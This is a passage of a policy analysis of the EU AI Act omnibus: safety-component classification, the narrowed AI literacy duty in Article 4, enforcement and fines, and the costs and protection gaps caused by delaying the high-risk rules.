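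A lift might have two AI systems. One detects people in the doorway and stops the doors, so it is a safety component. The other improves efficiency by predicting where passengers are waiting and sending lifts to the busiest floors. It is not a safety component unless a fault in it could endanger someone, for example by moving the lift while the doors were open.

The change is therefore smaller than the list in paragraph 1a suggests. Parliament and the Council explain in recital 7 that the provider determines a system's intended purpose, which gives providers some influence over whether the system has a safety function. But a provider cannot avoid the high-risk rules just by calling a dangerous system a convenience feature, because the test of what happens when the system fails does not depend on the provider's description. Paragraph 1c may matter more to makers of wireless products, since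 it removes some products from the high-risk category.

The new wording also affects critical infrastructure, where Annex III covers AI used as a safety component in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, among other areas. Because paragraph 1a applies to the whole Act, a water company's software for reducing pumping costs would normally fall outside Annex III unless its failure could endanger people.

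The diagnostic software is still high-risk because it is itself a medical device that needs an outside assessment, whether or not it is a component of another product.

The omnibus also clarifies that a manufacturer does not need a notified body merely because its product contains high-risk AI. Where product law lets companies that follow harmonised standards assess their own products, as it does for many toys, they can still do so if they have also followed harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements in Section 2. Most of those standards are unfinished, so toy makers cannot yet use self-assessment for toys with high-risk AI.

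### The power to remove overlapping duties

For products that remain in Section A, Article 2(13) gives the Commission a new power to limit duties that overlap with equally protective product law. The limit must not reduce the AI Act's overall level of protection. The power covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which mainly contain duties of providers, importers and distributors.

The medical device company has a good case for relief from duties that device law already imposes, such as risk management. It would have a weaker case for relief from duties on biased training data, unless it could show that device law deals with that problem as well as the AI Act does. The Commission would have to specify which systems and duties each limit covers, how far it goes, and under what conditions it applies.

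Article 2(13) does not by itself relieve companies of any duty, as SRD Rechtsanwälte also stress. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to adopt the delegated acts, and Parliament and the Council then have three months to consider objections. If all three institutions use their full time, manufacturers may not know which duties they can drop until November 2027, nine months before the rules apply to them. The Commission's power does not extend to Article 26, so it cannot relieve hospitals of their own duties.

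## How was the AI literacy duty narrowed?

Article 4, the AI literacy duty, has applied to providers and deployers of all kinds of AI systems since 2 February 2025. The 2024 Act required them to do their best to give their staff a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since 27 July 2026, they have only had to support the development of their staff's AI literacy. The Commission had proposed taking the duty away from companies, but Parliament and some governments wanted to keep it.

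Article 3(56) defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harm. The omnibus did not change this definition. According to *AI literacy*, guidance from the German federal regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the duty also covers people outside the company who use AI on its behalf, such as contractors.

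### How the wording changed

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act contained no literacy duty. Parliament and the Council added one during the negotiations, so the Act's impact assessment did not cover it, as the Commission pointed out in its 2025 staff document.

Under the 2024 text, providers and deployers had to take measures to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy". They had to consider what their staff already knew, the context in which staff would use the system, and the people it would affect. The Act did not define "sufficient". Data Protection Report's *AI literacy the Commission's pointers on building your programme* (2025) noted that the Act gave little detail about what compliance would look like.

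The table compares the 2024 text with the three later versions.

| | 2024 Act | Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Council draft, February 2026 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Providers and deployers | Commission and member states | Commission and member states | Providers and deployers |
| What they must do | Take measures to ensure literacy, "to their best extent" | Encourage companies to take measures | Encourage companies to take measures | Take measures to support its development |
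| Level of literacy | "Sufficient" | "Sufficient", but only as the aim of the encouragement | "Sufficient", but only as the aim of the encouragement | None set |
| Role of public bodies | None in Article 4 | Encouragement | Encouragement, with recommendations from the AI Board | Support, practical examples and recommendations from the AI Board |

The Commission's version would have ended the legal obligation on companies, as the law firm William Fry explained, and left only non-binding encouragement.

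The Council's February draft kept that approach. It required the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, to recommend "non-binding common objectives". It also added a paragraph to remind companies that the Act's training duties for high-risk systems still existed.

Parliament wanted to keep the duty on companies but make it more proportionate, according to the Global Advertising Lawyers Alliance, a network of law firms. The Council later accepted a weaker duty on companies. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* describes the wording that became law.

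Under the final Article 4, providers and deployers must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" but do not have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". This explicit exemption changes less than it appears to, because the earlier duty only required them to do their best.

The removal of the word "sufficient" matters more. Under the 2024 text, an authority could ask whether staff understood AI well enough for their work, although the law did not define "sufficient". Now it can only ask whether the company took suitable measures, so a company whose staff learned little may still comply.

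Companies must still take account of their staff's knowledge, the context in which the AI is used and the people it affects. This requirement has almost the same wording as in the 2024 text, and it is now the main ground on which an authority could criticise a training programme.

### What the governments wanted

Germany was the most critical of the 2024 duty. In comments the Council of the EU collected on the February draft, Germany wrote that Article 4 had "caused too many uncertainties among businesses". It asked for a recital on the importance of AI literacy and on managers' general responsibility for choosing and deploying staff. It also wanted practical guidelines and free online courses. Spain had no objection to the draft.

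Estonia and Slovenia wanted the duty to stay with companies. Estonia thought member states and the Commission should help companies, especially small ones, but should not take over their responsibility. Its suggested wording would have required companies to "take measures to ensure a sufficient level" of literacy. On paper this was stricter than the 2024 text, which included the words "to their best extent". Estonia may not have intended this, because it was editing the Commission's sentence, which had already dropped those words.

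Slovenia proposed restoring the 2024 duty almost unchanged. It argued that public support should not replace "clear and binding obligations", and that staff needed to know how AI systems work, where they fail and how they can affect human rights. Belgium insisted on shared responsibility.

Some governments were more concerned about what the new public duty would involve. Poland asked the Commission for common guidelines, training materials and funding for small companies and public bodies. Sweden wanted the text to limit member states to "existing structures and resources", so that the duty would not increase their budgets. Slovakia suggested measurable, non-binding goals.

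Portugal warned that literacy standards would diverge if each country decided alone how to promote literacy, and asked for common minimum elements. It also complained that the draft was unclear about supervision. That objection was fair because a market surveillance authority can hardly supervise companies that have no duty to meet. Returning the duty to companies solved that problem, but the final Article 4 still contains nothing about how authorities should supervise compliance.

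The final law is closest to Estonia's approach, in which companies have the duty and public bodies help them fulfil it. But Estonia wanted to keep the "sufficient level" wording, which the final law drops.

Opinion outside the institutions was also divided. In March, the European Policy Centre's *AI literacy is not a luxury* (2026) called the weakened literacy rules a critical but often overlooked problem. Once the final text was in force, AI Campus's *EU AI Act* (2026) welcomed it as a pragmatic adjustment. AI Campus, a publicly funded German training provider, offers free courses on Article 4, so it had an interest in the duty being kept.

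### Did the duty burden small companies?

In recital 8, the European Parliament and Council say they made the change mainly because "stringent obligations" did not suit every kind of provider and deployer, and because data showed an extra compliance burden, "particularly for smaller enterprises".

The first reason, which the Commission originally put as an objection to a "one-size-fits-all solution", is weak because the 2024 text already required companies to adapt their measures to their staff and the context. A bakery using a chatbot to write advertisements did not need the same training as a bank using AI to score loan applicants.

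The second reason comes almost unchanged from the European Commission's proposal, so the data probably come from the Commission's staff document. In September 2025 the Commission surveyed companies that had signed the AI Pact, a pledge to meet some of the Act's requirements early. It received 44 responses, almost half from companies with more than 750 employees and about a quarter from companies with fewer than ten.

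On literacy, 54% (20 of 37 answers) said they had faced extra costs because it was unclear what Article 4 required, even though they had already been taking their own measures. About 36% put the extra cost at up to €10,000 a year, 17% at between €10,000 and €50,000, and 8% at more than €100,000.

The survey is decent evidence that the vague wording cost some companies money, but its overall figures do not show whether small companies paid more than large ones. The Commission itself wrote that the duty is "more costly for larger companies" because it concerns staff training, and it therefore assumed a much lower average cost than the survey suggested.

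The Commission estimated the savings from abolishing the duty in three steps.

1. It took the 1.65 million EU companies with ten or more employees.
2. It multiplied them by 13.5%, the share that used AI, which gave 222,750 companies.
3. It assumed that Article 4 cost each of them up to €1,000 a year beyond the training they would have provided anyway.

The result was an estimated saving of up to €222.75 million a year, between half and three quarters of the €297 million to €433 million the Commission expected the AI bill to save in total. The largest single saving therefore depends on the €1,000 figure, which is a rough judgement. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) criticises the estimates for the whole digital package as overly simplistic and one-sided.

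The calculation also leaves out companies with fewer than ten employees. These make up about 94% of the EU's small and medium-sized companies, and the argument about small companies should matter most to them.

Recital 8 could still be right in relative terms. A company with 15 employees and one with 15,000 both have to find out what the law requires, and a €1,000 legal bill matters more to the smaller one. But if the problem was uncertainty, the Commission could have reduced it with clearer guidance and examples, without lowering the standard.

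The final law will also save less than the Commission estimated, because the estimate assumed that companies would have no duty. Companies still have to decide which measures are enough. *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (Velasco, Pal and Schneider, 2026) concludes that the new wording reduces companies' legal exposure but leaves the duty vague.

### Do companies train their staff anyway?

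The Commission argued that companies provide AI training even without a legal duty, because they want staff to use AI responsibly and effectively. A 2025 World Economic Forum survey, cited by Velasco and colleagues, gives this some support. In it, 77% of employers planned to retrain staff or improve their skills for working alongside AI, but that figure doesn't show how many had provided the training.

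The Commission has also collected examples of literacy programmes in an online repository. It gathered them through two surveys, according to data.europa.eu's *Helping citizens understand AI*. The examples show that organisations of every size can run such programmes, but they cannot be used to estimate how common the programmes are, because organisations with nothing to report had little reason to take part in the surveys.

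The content of the training is a bigger problem. Velasco and colleagues argue that most corporate training aims at productivity, teaching people to get good results from AI. But Article 4 is also about recognising risks and possible harm. A recruiter could become very quick at using the CV-screening tool without learning that it might rank women lower than equally qualified men.

They also found no published evidence that any literacy programme, public or private, does what Article 4 requires, partly because researchers designed the existing tests of AI literacy for students and the general public. The lack of evidence supports the Commission's doubts about whether the duty was working, but does not show that it had failed. When the Commission proposed abolishing the duty, it had applied for less than ten months and authorities had not begun to enforce it.

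Abolishing the duty saves companies little if they already provide the right training. If they train staff only to be more productive, they leave a gap that the duty was meant to close. The Commission's argument would be strongest if companies were already teaching their staff about risks, but the Commission had no data on whether they were.

Meanwhile, more people are using AI at work. Velasco and colleagues report that 20% of EU companies with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier, and that nearly a quarter of European workers use it for work tasks. National rates for companies range from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark. At the 2025 rate, the old duty would cost up to €330 million a year by the Commission's method, but many more people would also need the training.

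### Guidance on the new duty

The Bundesnetzagentur has published some of the most detailed guidance on the new wording. It recommends that organisations:

- identify who uses which AI systems, for what purpose and with what risks;
- design measures that fit those people and systems;
- keep records of the content, length and participants, and update the training when the systems change.

Organisations can choose any training format, from self-study to a multi-stage course. They do not need a certificate, an external trainer or a special AI officer. Provimedia's *AI Literacy under Article 4 of the EU AI Act* quotes the Commission's advice that organisations can keep an internal record of their training, and warns against anyone who sells certificates as a legal requirement.

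Two guides that the Dutch data protection authority published in March and October 2025 are still useful. In the second, the authority recommends that organisations identify their needs, set objectives, carry out the training and evaluate it. These steps do not depend on the word "sufficient", so a company that followed them before July 2026 has no reason to start again. SAIG, a website on the Dutch rules, summarises both guides.

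The omnibus gave the Commission and the AI Board new tasks but no deadlines for them. The Commission must use its online information platform for the AI Act to publish practical examples of how to comply. The Board must adopt recommendations with common objectives. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that member states shared their experience of AI literacy at the Board's meeting on 18 November 2026, but it mentions no recommendations. The Board expects to meet again in early March.

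In recital 8, Parliament and the Council suggest basing this work on two existing frameworks, one covering citizens' general digital skills and the other covering AI literacy in primary and secondary schools. Neither is specific to a job such as screening applicants.

Velasco and colleagues propose a framework based on how people use AI at work. Everyone in an organisation would learn the basics, including that AI can invent facts or be biased. People who use AI in their jobs would also learn how to check its output and when to ask for help. People who oversee high-risk systems would need to recognise malfunctions and bias and know when to override the system, and their employer would assess their competence at least once a year. The proposal has no legal force, but it would give a small company a clearer starting point than Article 4 does. Velasco and colleagues advise against certificates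 until researchers have a reliable way to test what people have learned.

### One video for the recruiters

Suppose the retailer shows all its recruiters one ten-minute video about the CV-screening tool. The video explains how to upload applications and read the rankings, but not how the tool can go wrong or when to overrule it.

Under the 2024 wording, this would probably have been a breach. A large retailer could easily have done more, so it had not acted "to its best extent", and recruiters who did not know the tool's weaknesses hardly had a sufficient understanding of it. In its 2025 answers to companies, reproduced in Sidley's *EU Commission AI literacy questions and answers*, the Commission also warned that simply asking staff to read the instructions might be "ineffective and insufficient". It added that high-risk systems might need extra measures.

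Under the Commission's proposal, the retailer could have shown no video at all.

The final wording makes the case harder to judge. The retailer could argue that the video is a measure that supports the development of AI literacy, if only a little. An authority could answer that the retailer ignored the hiring context and the applicants affected. The authority has the better argument, because Article 4 still requires companies to consider both. The Bundesnetzagentur also expects organisations to consider the risks of the specific system they use.

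The change would matter more in an inspection. Under the old wording, if a recruiter could not explain what the tool's scores meant, an authority could have used that as evidence that the training was insufficient. Under the new wording, that would be weak evidence, because the retailer does not have to guarantee what any individual knows. The authority would have to show that the training itself was unsuitable.

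The retailer could reduce its risk fairly cheaply by adding an hour of training with examples of good applicants the tool ranked too low, explaining when and how to overrule a ranking, and recording who attended.

### The stricter duty that does not apply yet

Article 26(2) will require much more of the retailer, which will have to put competent, trained people in charge of the tool. The video alone would not be enough, because a recruiter who has never learned how the tool fails is not competent to oversee it.

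The Commission used this stricter duty to justify removing the general one. It wrote in the explanatory text of its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) that "training obligations for high-risk deployers remain". But the same proposal postponed those obligations. The final law also postpones them, to December 2027 in the retailer's case.

Until then, Article 4 is the only rule in the AI Act that requires the retailer to train its recruiters, and the omnibus weakened it 16 months before the stricter duty begins. The omnibus kept the training and oversight duties for high-risk systems in the Act, but they do not bind anyone yet, so Velasco and colleagues are slightly wrong to describe them as still "in force under the amended law".

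The retailer may also lack the information it needs to train its recruiters well, because the omnibus postponed the CV-screening company's duty to supply detailed instructions. Recruiters could learn that AI makes mistakes but not which mistakes this tool tends to make.

The gap will last much longer for some deployers. If the exemption for existing systems covers the retailer's version of the tool, Article 4 could remain for years the Act's only rule on training the retailer's recruiters.

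The warehouse operator with the AI-equipped robot could have neither duty, because Article 2(2) will exclude high-risk AI in machinery from both Article 4 and Article 26 once the new classification rules apply.

Parliament and the Council could have avoided most of this by keeping the 2024 wording for the uses listed in Annex III until Article 26(2) applied. This would have spared a bakery with a chatbot from the stronger duty while keeping it for employers that use AI to choose between job applicants.

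### What a breach can lead to

National market surveillance authorities enforce Article 4, while the AI Office supports companies and member states, according to the European Commission's *AI talent, skills and literacy*. The Commission updated its guidance on 27 July 2026, the day the new wording took effect. 9am.works, a company blog, quotes the Commission as saying that authorities would start enforcing the rules on 2 August and "could impose penalties" for breaches of Article 4.

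The old wording was therefore gone six days before enforcement began. It had applied for almost 18 months, and it is unclear whether an authority could still punish a company for ignoring it. Ropes & Gray's *Five takeaways from the EU Commission's AI literacy Q&As* reports that when companies asked about breaches from before August 2026, the Commission replied only that "the prohibitions apply since 2 February 2025". This did not answer the question, because Article 4 imposes a duty, not a prohibition.

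The AI Act sets no specific fine for breaking Article 4. Article 99 allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices, and up to €15 million or 3% for breaches of a list of other provisions. Cabral (2025) points out that the literacy duty is in neither group, so the Act currently sets no maximum fine for the retailer's poor training video. The retailer could eventually face a large fine for leaving oversight to an untrained recruiter, because Article 26 is on the list.

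Article 4 is not on the list of provisions in Article 99(4), which sets a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of turnover. Some guides get this wrong. Annexa, for example, puts Article 4 under Article 99(4) and gives the maximum as €7.5 million or 1.5% of turnover.

The duty can be enforced even though the Act sets no specific fine for breaching it. As Cabral explains, authorities have non-monetary powers, and member states can create their own penalties under Article 99(1). In February 2026, France worried that people might read the omission as ruling out fines for such breaches, and asked for a clarification that national penalties can include administrative fines. The Act probably already allows such fines, because Article 99(1) covers all infringements of the Act, including those without a set maximum fine.

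The same poor training could therefore lead to a fine in one country and a warning in another. Germany's implementing law took effect on 29 July 2026 and made the Bundesnetzagentur the responsible authority, according to 9am.works. In spring 2026, the Netherlands was still consulting on a draft law with its own penalty system.

Authorities may rarely pursue Article 4 by itself. Ropes & Gray reports that an Irish regulator said publicly that Article 4 would not be enforced on its own. The Commission also considers enforcement more likely when an incident can be traced to a lack of training. For the retailer, a case could begin with a discrimination complaint, and investigators might look at the training video only when they ask why nobody questioned the rankings.

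CMS's *European Commission clarifies literacy requirements under the AI Act* notes that companies may also face private claims. The Bundesnetzagentur warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, particularly if it leads to harm. The omnibus makes it harder for a job applicant rejected by a retailer to base a claim on Article 4 alone, because a recruiter's ignorance is no longer enough to show a breach. But the applicant could still use the recruiter's poor training as evidence that the retailer was careless.

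## How strong were the arguments for and against the delay?

The best argument for the delay was that complying before the standards were ready would have cost companies more and exposed them to greater legal risk. The Commission's surveys support this, although very few companies gave a figure for the extra cost. The best argument against the delay was that it enlarged the exemption for existing systems, which will keep some of them outside the high-risk rules long after December 2027. Most of the other arguments were predictions, because the high-risk rules had never applied to anyone.

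The evidence better supports a narrower delay than the one the EU adopted. A standard helps a provider test a hiring tool for bias, but an employer does not need one to tell applicants that it uses the tool.

### Could companies comply without standards?

DigitalEurope (2026) argued in *AI omnibus: a necessary pause to enable real simplification* that compliance was "not realistically possible" without harmonised standards, guidance and working national authorities. This was wrong for most companies, though perhaps not for makers of some biometric systems. The European Commission acknowledged in its staff document that companies could comply without standards.

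Caroli thought the standards got too much of the blame in the debate. The Act could legally apply without them, she wrote, but it could not work without national authorities, so the member states' delays were "an even more substantial factor". Hanane Taidi, head of the TIC Council, which represents companies that test and certify products, also told Euronews (2025) that the system could not fully function until those authorities existed. But missing authorities are mainly a reason to expect weak enforcement. They would not have stopped the CV-screening company from testing its tool and writing its technical file.

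There is better support for the weaker claim that companies could have complied but many did not know what compliance meant. In the Commission's survey of companies that had signed the AI Pact, 75% named unclear requirements and a lack of guidance as a challenge, and 52.5% named the late standards. In a separate panel of small and medium-sized companies, 30% said they were unsure about the law's scope and which rules applied to them, and 18% had trouble getting standards, guidance or other tools.

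The Commission's overdue guidelines on what counts as high-risk would have done more than any standard to solve the most common problem in that panel.

The Federation of German Industries (BDI) says in its *Digital fitness check* that companies will depend on up to 35 harmonised standards and typically need at least 12 months to put even one into practice. It therefore asked for a 24-month delay to all the high-risk rules and to fines.

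If BDI is right about the 12 months, the delay is too short. The standards on bias and data quality may gain legal effect only about three months before the rules apply to Annex III systems. Companies can start earlier from the drafts published for comment, but they may have to redo some of the work.

### What would it have cost to apply the rules early?

The Commission's figures come mostly from its 2021 impact assessment for the original Act. In that assessment, the Commission estimated that compliance would cost at most about €10,000 for a high-risk system whose provider already follows standard business procedures. Some systems would also need verification, which would cost another €3,000 to €7,500.

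Industry used much higher figures. CECIMO's March 2026 *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* says that a small or medium-sized company developing a high-risk system could face initial costs of up to €319,000 and up to €150,000 a year after that. It also cites an initial cost of €600,000, including certification and staff, and says this would reduce such companies' profits by 30–40%. CECIMO represents makers of manufacturing technology. The other signatories included COCIR, for makers of medical imaging and other electronic health equipment, and EFPIA, for drug companies (DigitalEurope, 2026).

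The statement attributes the €319,000 to the Commission's analysis, and DigitalEurope's online version traces it to the 2021 impact assessment. The Commission's €10,000 is probably so much lower than industry's €319,000 because it assumes that a company already has good procedures, while the higher figure seems to include the cost of setting them up.

DigitalEurope estimates that the AI Act could cost companies across the whole economy about €3.3 billion a year, according to Digital Watch's *DIGITALEUROPE urges changes to EU AI Act rules for industry*. The Commission's highest figure for providers of high-risk systems is €600 million a year, including verification. The two figures are not directly comparable because DigitalEurope's covers the whole Act.

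These figures mostly measure the cost of the rules themselves, which a delay only postpones. The signatories of the joint statement used theirs to argue for moving products such as medical devices out of the Act's direct scope. To show that the delay saved money, the Commission had to estimate how much more companies would have paid to comply before the standards existed.

It did so using the survey of AI Pact signatories. The signatories gave these answers when asked how much costs would rise without standards or similar tools.

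| Expected increase in costs | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Over 80% | 20% |
| 50–80% | 13.33% |
| 20–50% | 26.67% |
| No figure given | 40% |

The Commission concluded that costs would rise by 34% on average. It applied this percentage to annual costs of €200 million to €600 million, which gave a saving of €68 million to €204 million a year.

The staff document does not explain the 34%. The figure matches the survey if the Commission counted the first group as 80%, used the midpoints for the next two (65% and 35%), and treated everyone who gave no figure as expecting no increase. That last step would be a mistake, because a company that cannot estimate an increase may still expect one. The average among companies that gave a figure was about 57%, and using it would raise the estimated saving to between €113 million and €340 million a year.

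The larger problem is the small sample. The survey had 44 responses, but the percentages for this question are possible only with 15 or 30 answers, so either 9 or 18 companies gave a figure. Their figures were also forecasts. The Commission itself wrote that there were "no reliable calculations for compliance costs" under the Act.

The Commission also listed the saving as recurring every year, but it can last only as long as the delay, at most 16 months. At the Commission's highest estimate, the total saving is no more than €272 million, a small part of the €5 billion that the Commission promised from the whole digital package by 2029 in its *Digital Omnibus* (2025) slides. If important standards are still missing in December 2027, companies will have to pay the extra cost after all.

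It is therefore likely that the delay saved companies money, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

### Would European companies have lost ground?

Business groups also argued that the rules would hold Europe back in AI. The joint industry statement says that Europe "cannot afford to impose additional burdens" on companies that are already investing heavily in digital technology. Digital Watch's report on DigitalEurope's campaign puts the EU's share of global AI investment at about 7.5%. The European AI Forum, which represents AI start-ups, welcomed the later deadlines because companies could adopt the standards before facing penalties.

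This would justify a delay only if the high-risk rules discouraged investment and hurt European companies more than their competitors. The first condition is plausible for small companies, since a fixed legal cost takes a larger share of their budget. The second is more doubtful, because the Act and the delay both apply to American and Chinese providers that sell in the EU, so neither gives European companies an advantage at home. European companies may still suffer more from the rules if they sell a larger share of their products in Europe.

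The EU does attract less AI investment than the United States, but this does not show that the Act caused the gap. Fattahi (2025), in *EU's AI Regulatory Pivot*, puts AI investment in 2024 at €19 billion in the EU and $109 billion in the United States. None of the Act's duties applied until February 2025. Some investors may have held back because they expected the rules, but Fattahi gives other causes, including the loss of AI talent to other regions, and doubts that the delay will remove those causes.

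Medical device makers' high-risk duties were not due until August 2027, so the August 2026 deadline had little to do with the argument in their case. DigitalEurope (2026) wrote that medical technology companies were "already struggling" with overlapping assessments. A delay gives them more time to deal with the overlap but does not remove it.

The weakest of the main arguments for the delay was a prediction about investment. Its supporters offered no evidence that an extra 16 months would change where companies build AI.

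### Did companies need a fixed later date?

Most business groups wanted a fixed date instead of the Commission's conditional one. Luxembourg's industry federation, FEDIL (2026), argued that rules could not provide stability if they depended on "the uncertain availability of technical standards". AFME's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), written for banks and other financial companies, called the delay the highest priority and asked for a fixed date in December 2027. BDI also wanted a fixed date. The German AI association, KIBV (2026), disagreed and listed the conditional start among the proposal's "meaningful steps".

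Two EU data protection bodies shared the majority's doubts about the conditional date: the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), they asked lawmakers to consider whether a movable deadline would undermine legal certainty.

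This was a good argument against the conditional date, but it did not by itself support a later one, because the original date, 2 August 2026, was also fixed. Companies became unsure of that date because the EU was openly considering changing it, and they stayed unsure until the omnibus became law. In *Digital Omnibus*, Willems was mainly worried about this period. He represented employers in the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, and urged lawmakers to finish quickly so that everyone would know the rules in time.

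Once the Commission had proposed a delay and both Parliament and the Council had supported it, rejecting it would have been unfair to companies that had slowed their preparations. That was a reason to finish the bill in spring 2026, but not to propose it in 2025.

AFME had also asked for a clear timetable for the final standards and guidelines, but the omnibus does not provide one. Banks now know when their credit-scoring systems must comply, but not when all the standards explaining how to comply will be available.

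### What other laws give a rejected job applicant

Opponents argued that the delay would leave people without protection from AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a benefit, or whom the police investigate. According to *EU AI Act implementation* (Haynes, 2026), some civil society groups saw the omnibus as a retreat from hard-won rights. The data protection authorities were "sincerely concerned" about the delay's effect on fundamental rights while AI was changing so fast.

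The usual reply is that other laws still apply. This reply is strong in the case of the diagnostic software, because medical device law already requires an outside assessment before sale. It is weaker for the CV-screening tool, which no comparable safety law covers.

Suppose a woman applies for a job at the retailer, and the tool ranks her too low for an interview because it learned from past hiring to rank men higher. Two sets of laws could help her.

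The first, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect a person. Where it allows such decisions, the applicant can usually ask for a human review, contest the result and obtain an explanation of the logic. These rights may not apply if a recruiter makes the final decision. The applicant could cite a 2023 credit-scoring case, in which the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a score can itself be an automated decision if the company receiving it relies heavily on it. But she would have to show that the retailer's recruiters mostly followed the ranking.

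The second is equality law, which forbids sex discrimination in hiring whether a person or a machine causes it. If she can show facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove there was none. But those facts are hard for her to find. In 2012 the Court of Justice ruled that a rejected applicant has no right under equality law to learn whether the employer hired somebody else, although a refusal to give any information can count against the employer.

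The table compares her position under these laws with what the high-risk rules would have added.

| What she needs | Under the GDPR and equality law | What the AI Act would have added |
|---|---|---|
| To learn that the retailer used the tool | Notice that it processes her data, and of any fully automated decision | Notice even if the tool only helped a recruiter decide |
| To learn why it rejected her | An explanation of the logic of a fully automated decision | An explanation of the tool's role even if a recruiter decided |
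| To have someone reconsider | Usually a human review of a fully automated decision | A trained recruiter able to overrule the ranking, but no personal right to a review |
| To prove bias | A shift in the burden of proof once she has enough facts | Bias checks, logs and a technical file that authorities can inspect, though she cannot |
| Compensation | Available under both laws | None |

Existing law therefore gives her better remedies, but the AI Act would have made it easier to discover that she needed one. It would also have required the CV-screening company to look for the bias before selling the tool, which could have prevented the harm. The GDPR probably requires the retailer to assess the tool's risks to applicants' data and rights, but the retailer cannot do this well if the company has never tested the tool for bias.

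Even without the delay, the AI Act would not have helped every applicant from August 2026. If the retailer already used an older version of the tool, the existing-systems exemption would have exempted it under the original timetable too, so at first the delay mainly affects people judged by newly marketed systems.

The gap also differs between sectors, with borrowers better protected than job applicants. The 2023 judgment was about credit scores, and since 20 November 2026 EU consumer credit rules have let people ask for an explanation and a human review when a lender's assessment uses automated processing. Borrowers still have to wait for the earlier check on the system itself. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) told leasing companies that the high-risk rules would not apply to systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness until December 2027.

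People who claim benefits can be worse off, because national law may authorise fully automated decisions if it includes safeguards. Because of the delay, a welfare office also does not yet have to assess a new system's effects on fundamental rights under Article 27. A separate data protection law covers policing and lets the police limit what they tell people about their data, so someone whom an AI system has wrongly marked as a suspect may never find out.

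Turki (2026), in *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO*, describes how Uber drivers used the right to see their own data to defend their employment rights. But the EU is now negotiating changes to the GDPR in the second omnibus bill. Turki reports that a European Trade Union Institute study found that the Commission's proposal would weaken workers' data protection rights. Member states agreed their own position on the bill on 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, writes that this position would weaken data protection and open up personal data for training AI.

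So the reply that other laws still apply is only partly convincing. It holds for remedies and regulated products, but it barely addresses prevention, and it relies on a data protection law that the EU may soon weaken. Nobody knows how many people the delay will harm, because nobody has counted the new high-risk systems or measured how often they discriminate.

### The duties that did not need standards

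The data protection authorities took a middle position on the delay. They accepted that some of the reasons for it might be "at least partially objective" and not fully under the Commission's control. But they pointed out that the high-risk duties differ in nature, and invited lawmakers to consider keeping the original date for some, such as the transparency duties. If lawmakers still postponed the rules, the authorities wanted everyone involved, especially the Commission, to keep the delay as short as possible.

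This was good advice, because the retailer did not need a harmonised standard to tell applicants about the CV-screening tool in a sentence in its job advertisements, or to give rejected applicants a basic explanation of the tool's role.

To keep these duties, lawmakers would also have had to keep the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. Companies whose systems were hard to classify would have had difficulty with this because the guidelines were late. But a hiring tool that ranks applicants is not hard to classify, and lawmakers could have applied the duties to the clearest uses first.

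Parliament and the Council postponed all the duties of deployers, including the simplest ones. Late standards and guidance are a much better reason to give the CV-screening company more time than to give the retailer more time. The Commission had warned that with no delay at all, the rules could be unworkable or "extremely costly", but keeping the simplest duties on schedule would not have caused either problem.

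### Does the wider exemption encourage a rush to market?

The data protection authorities also warned that a later start would let more systems qualify for the exemption for existing systems. They had already opposed such an exemption in 2021, when the Commission proposed the AI Act.

Critics of the exemption worry that companies will hurry to sell products before the cut-off. The CV-screening company could bring its launch forward from January 2028 to November 2027, perhaps before it had finished testing for bias, and the retailer would have a reason to buy the earlier version.

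There are reasons to doubt that companies will do this. The exemption ends when a system's design changes significantly, and companies often improve AI products. Some customers will also prefer a system that meets the rules, especially if they fear discrimination claims. The 2024 Act had already given companies the same reason to hurry before August 2026, so the omnibus mainly postponed an existing incentive.

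The argument holds even if no company brings a launch forward, because the exemption will cover every Annex III system that providers first sell in the EU during the extra 16 months, for as long as its design stays much the same. AI use by EU companies is growing quickly, so the later cut-off probably exempts many more products than the original one would have.

This is the most serious drawback of the delay, and lawmakers could have avoided it by keeping the cut-off at August 2026 and moving only the start of the duties. Systems sold in between would then have had to comply from December 2027. Providers would have complained about having to adapt products already on sale, but they have known the requirements since 2024. The original timetable already included a one-year gap of this kind for Annex I systems.

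### Did the delay penalise companies that had prepared?

Before the proposal, consumer groups warned that a delay would discourage companies from investing in compliance. Companies that were ready for August 2026 had already paid for engineers, lawyers and testing, while competitors that had done nothing could now spend their money on their products instead.

Industry's own cost figures make this argument stronger. If a small company spends up to €150,000 a year on compliance after the initial work, keeping its procedures running for the extra 16 months could cost as much as €200,000. Under the Commission's estimate of about €10,000 per system, the disadvantage is minor.

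The company that prepared early still benefits from the money it spent. The requirements have hardly changed, so it can use most of the work later, and it is less likely to sell a biased product and face a discrimination claim. But it may have trouble proving its advantage to customers. If the Commission is right that no system counts as high-risk before December 2027, the company probably cannot put the AI Act's CE marking on its tool until then.

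Nobody has published figures on how many companies were ready, so we don't know how many the delay treated unfairly. Some had started early, as the AI Pact shows, but many of these companies reported the same problems with unclear rules and late standards as everyone else in the Commission's survey, so some of them probably welcomed the extra time. The delay was unfair to companies that had finished preparing, but this was a weak reason to refuse any delay.

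### Will one delay lead to another?

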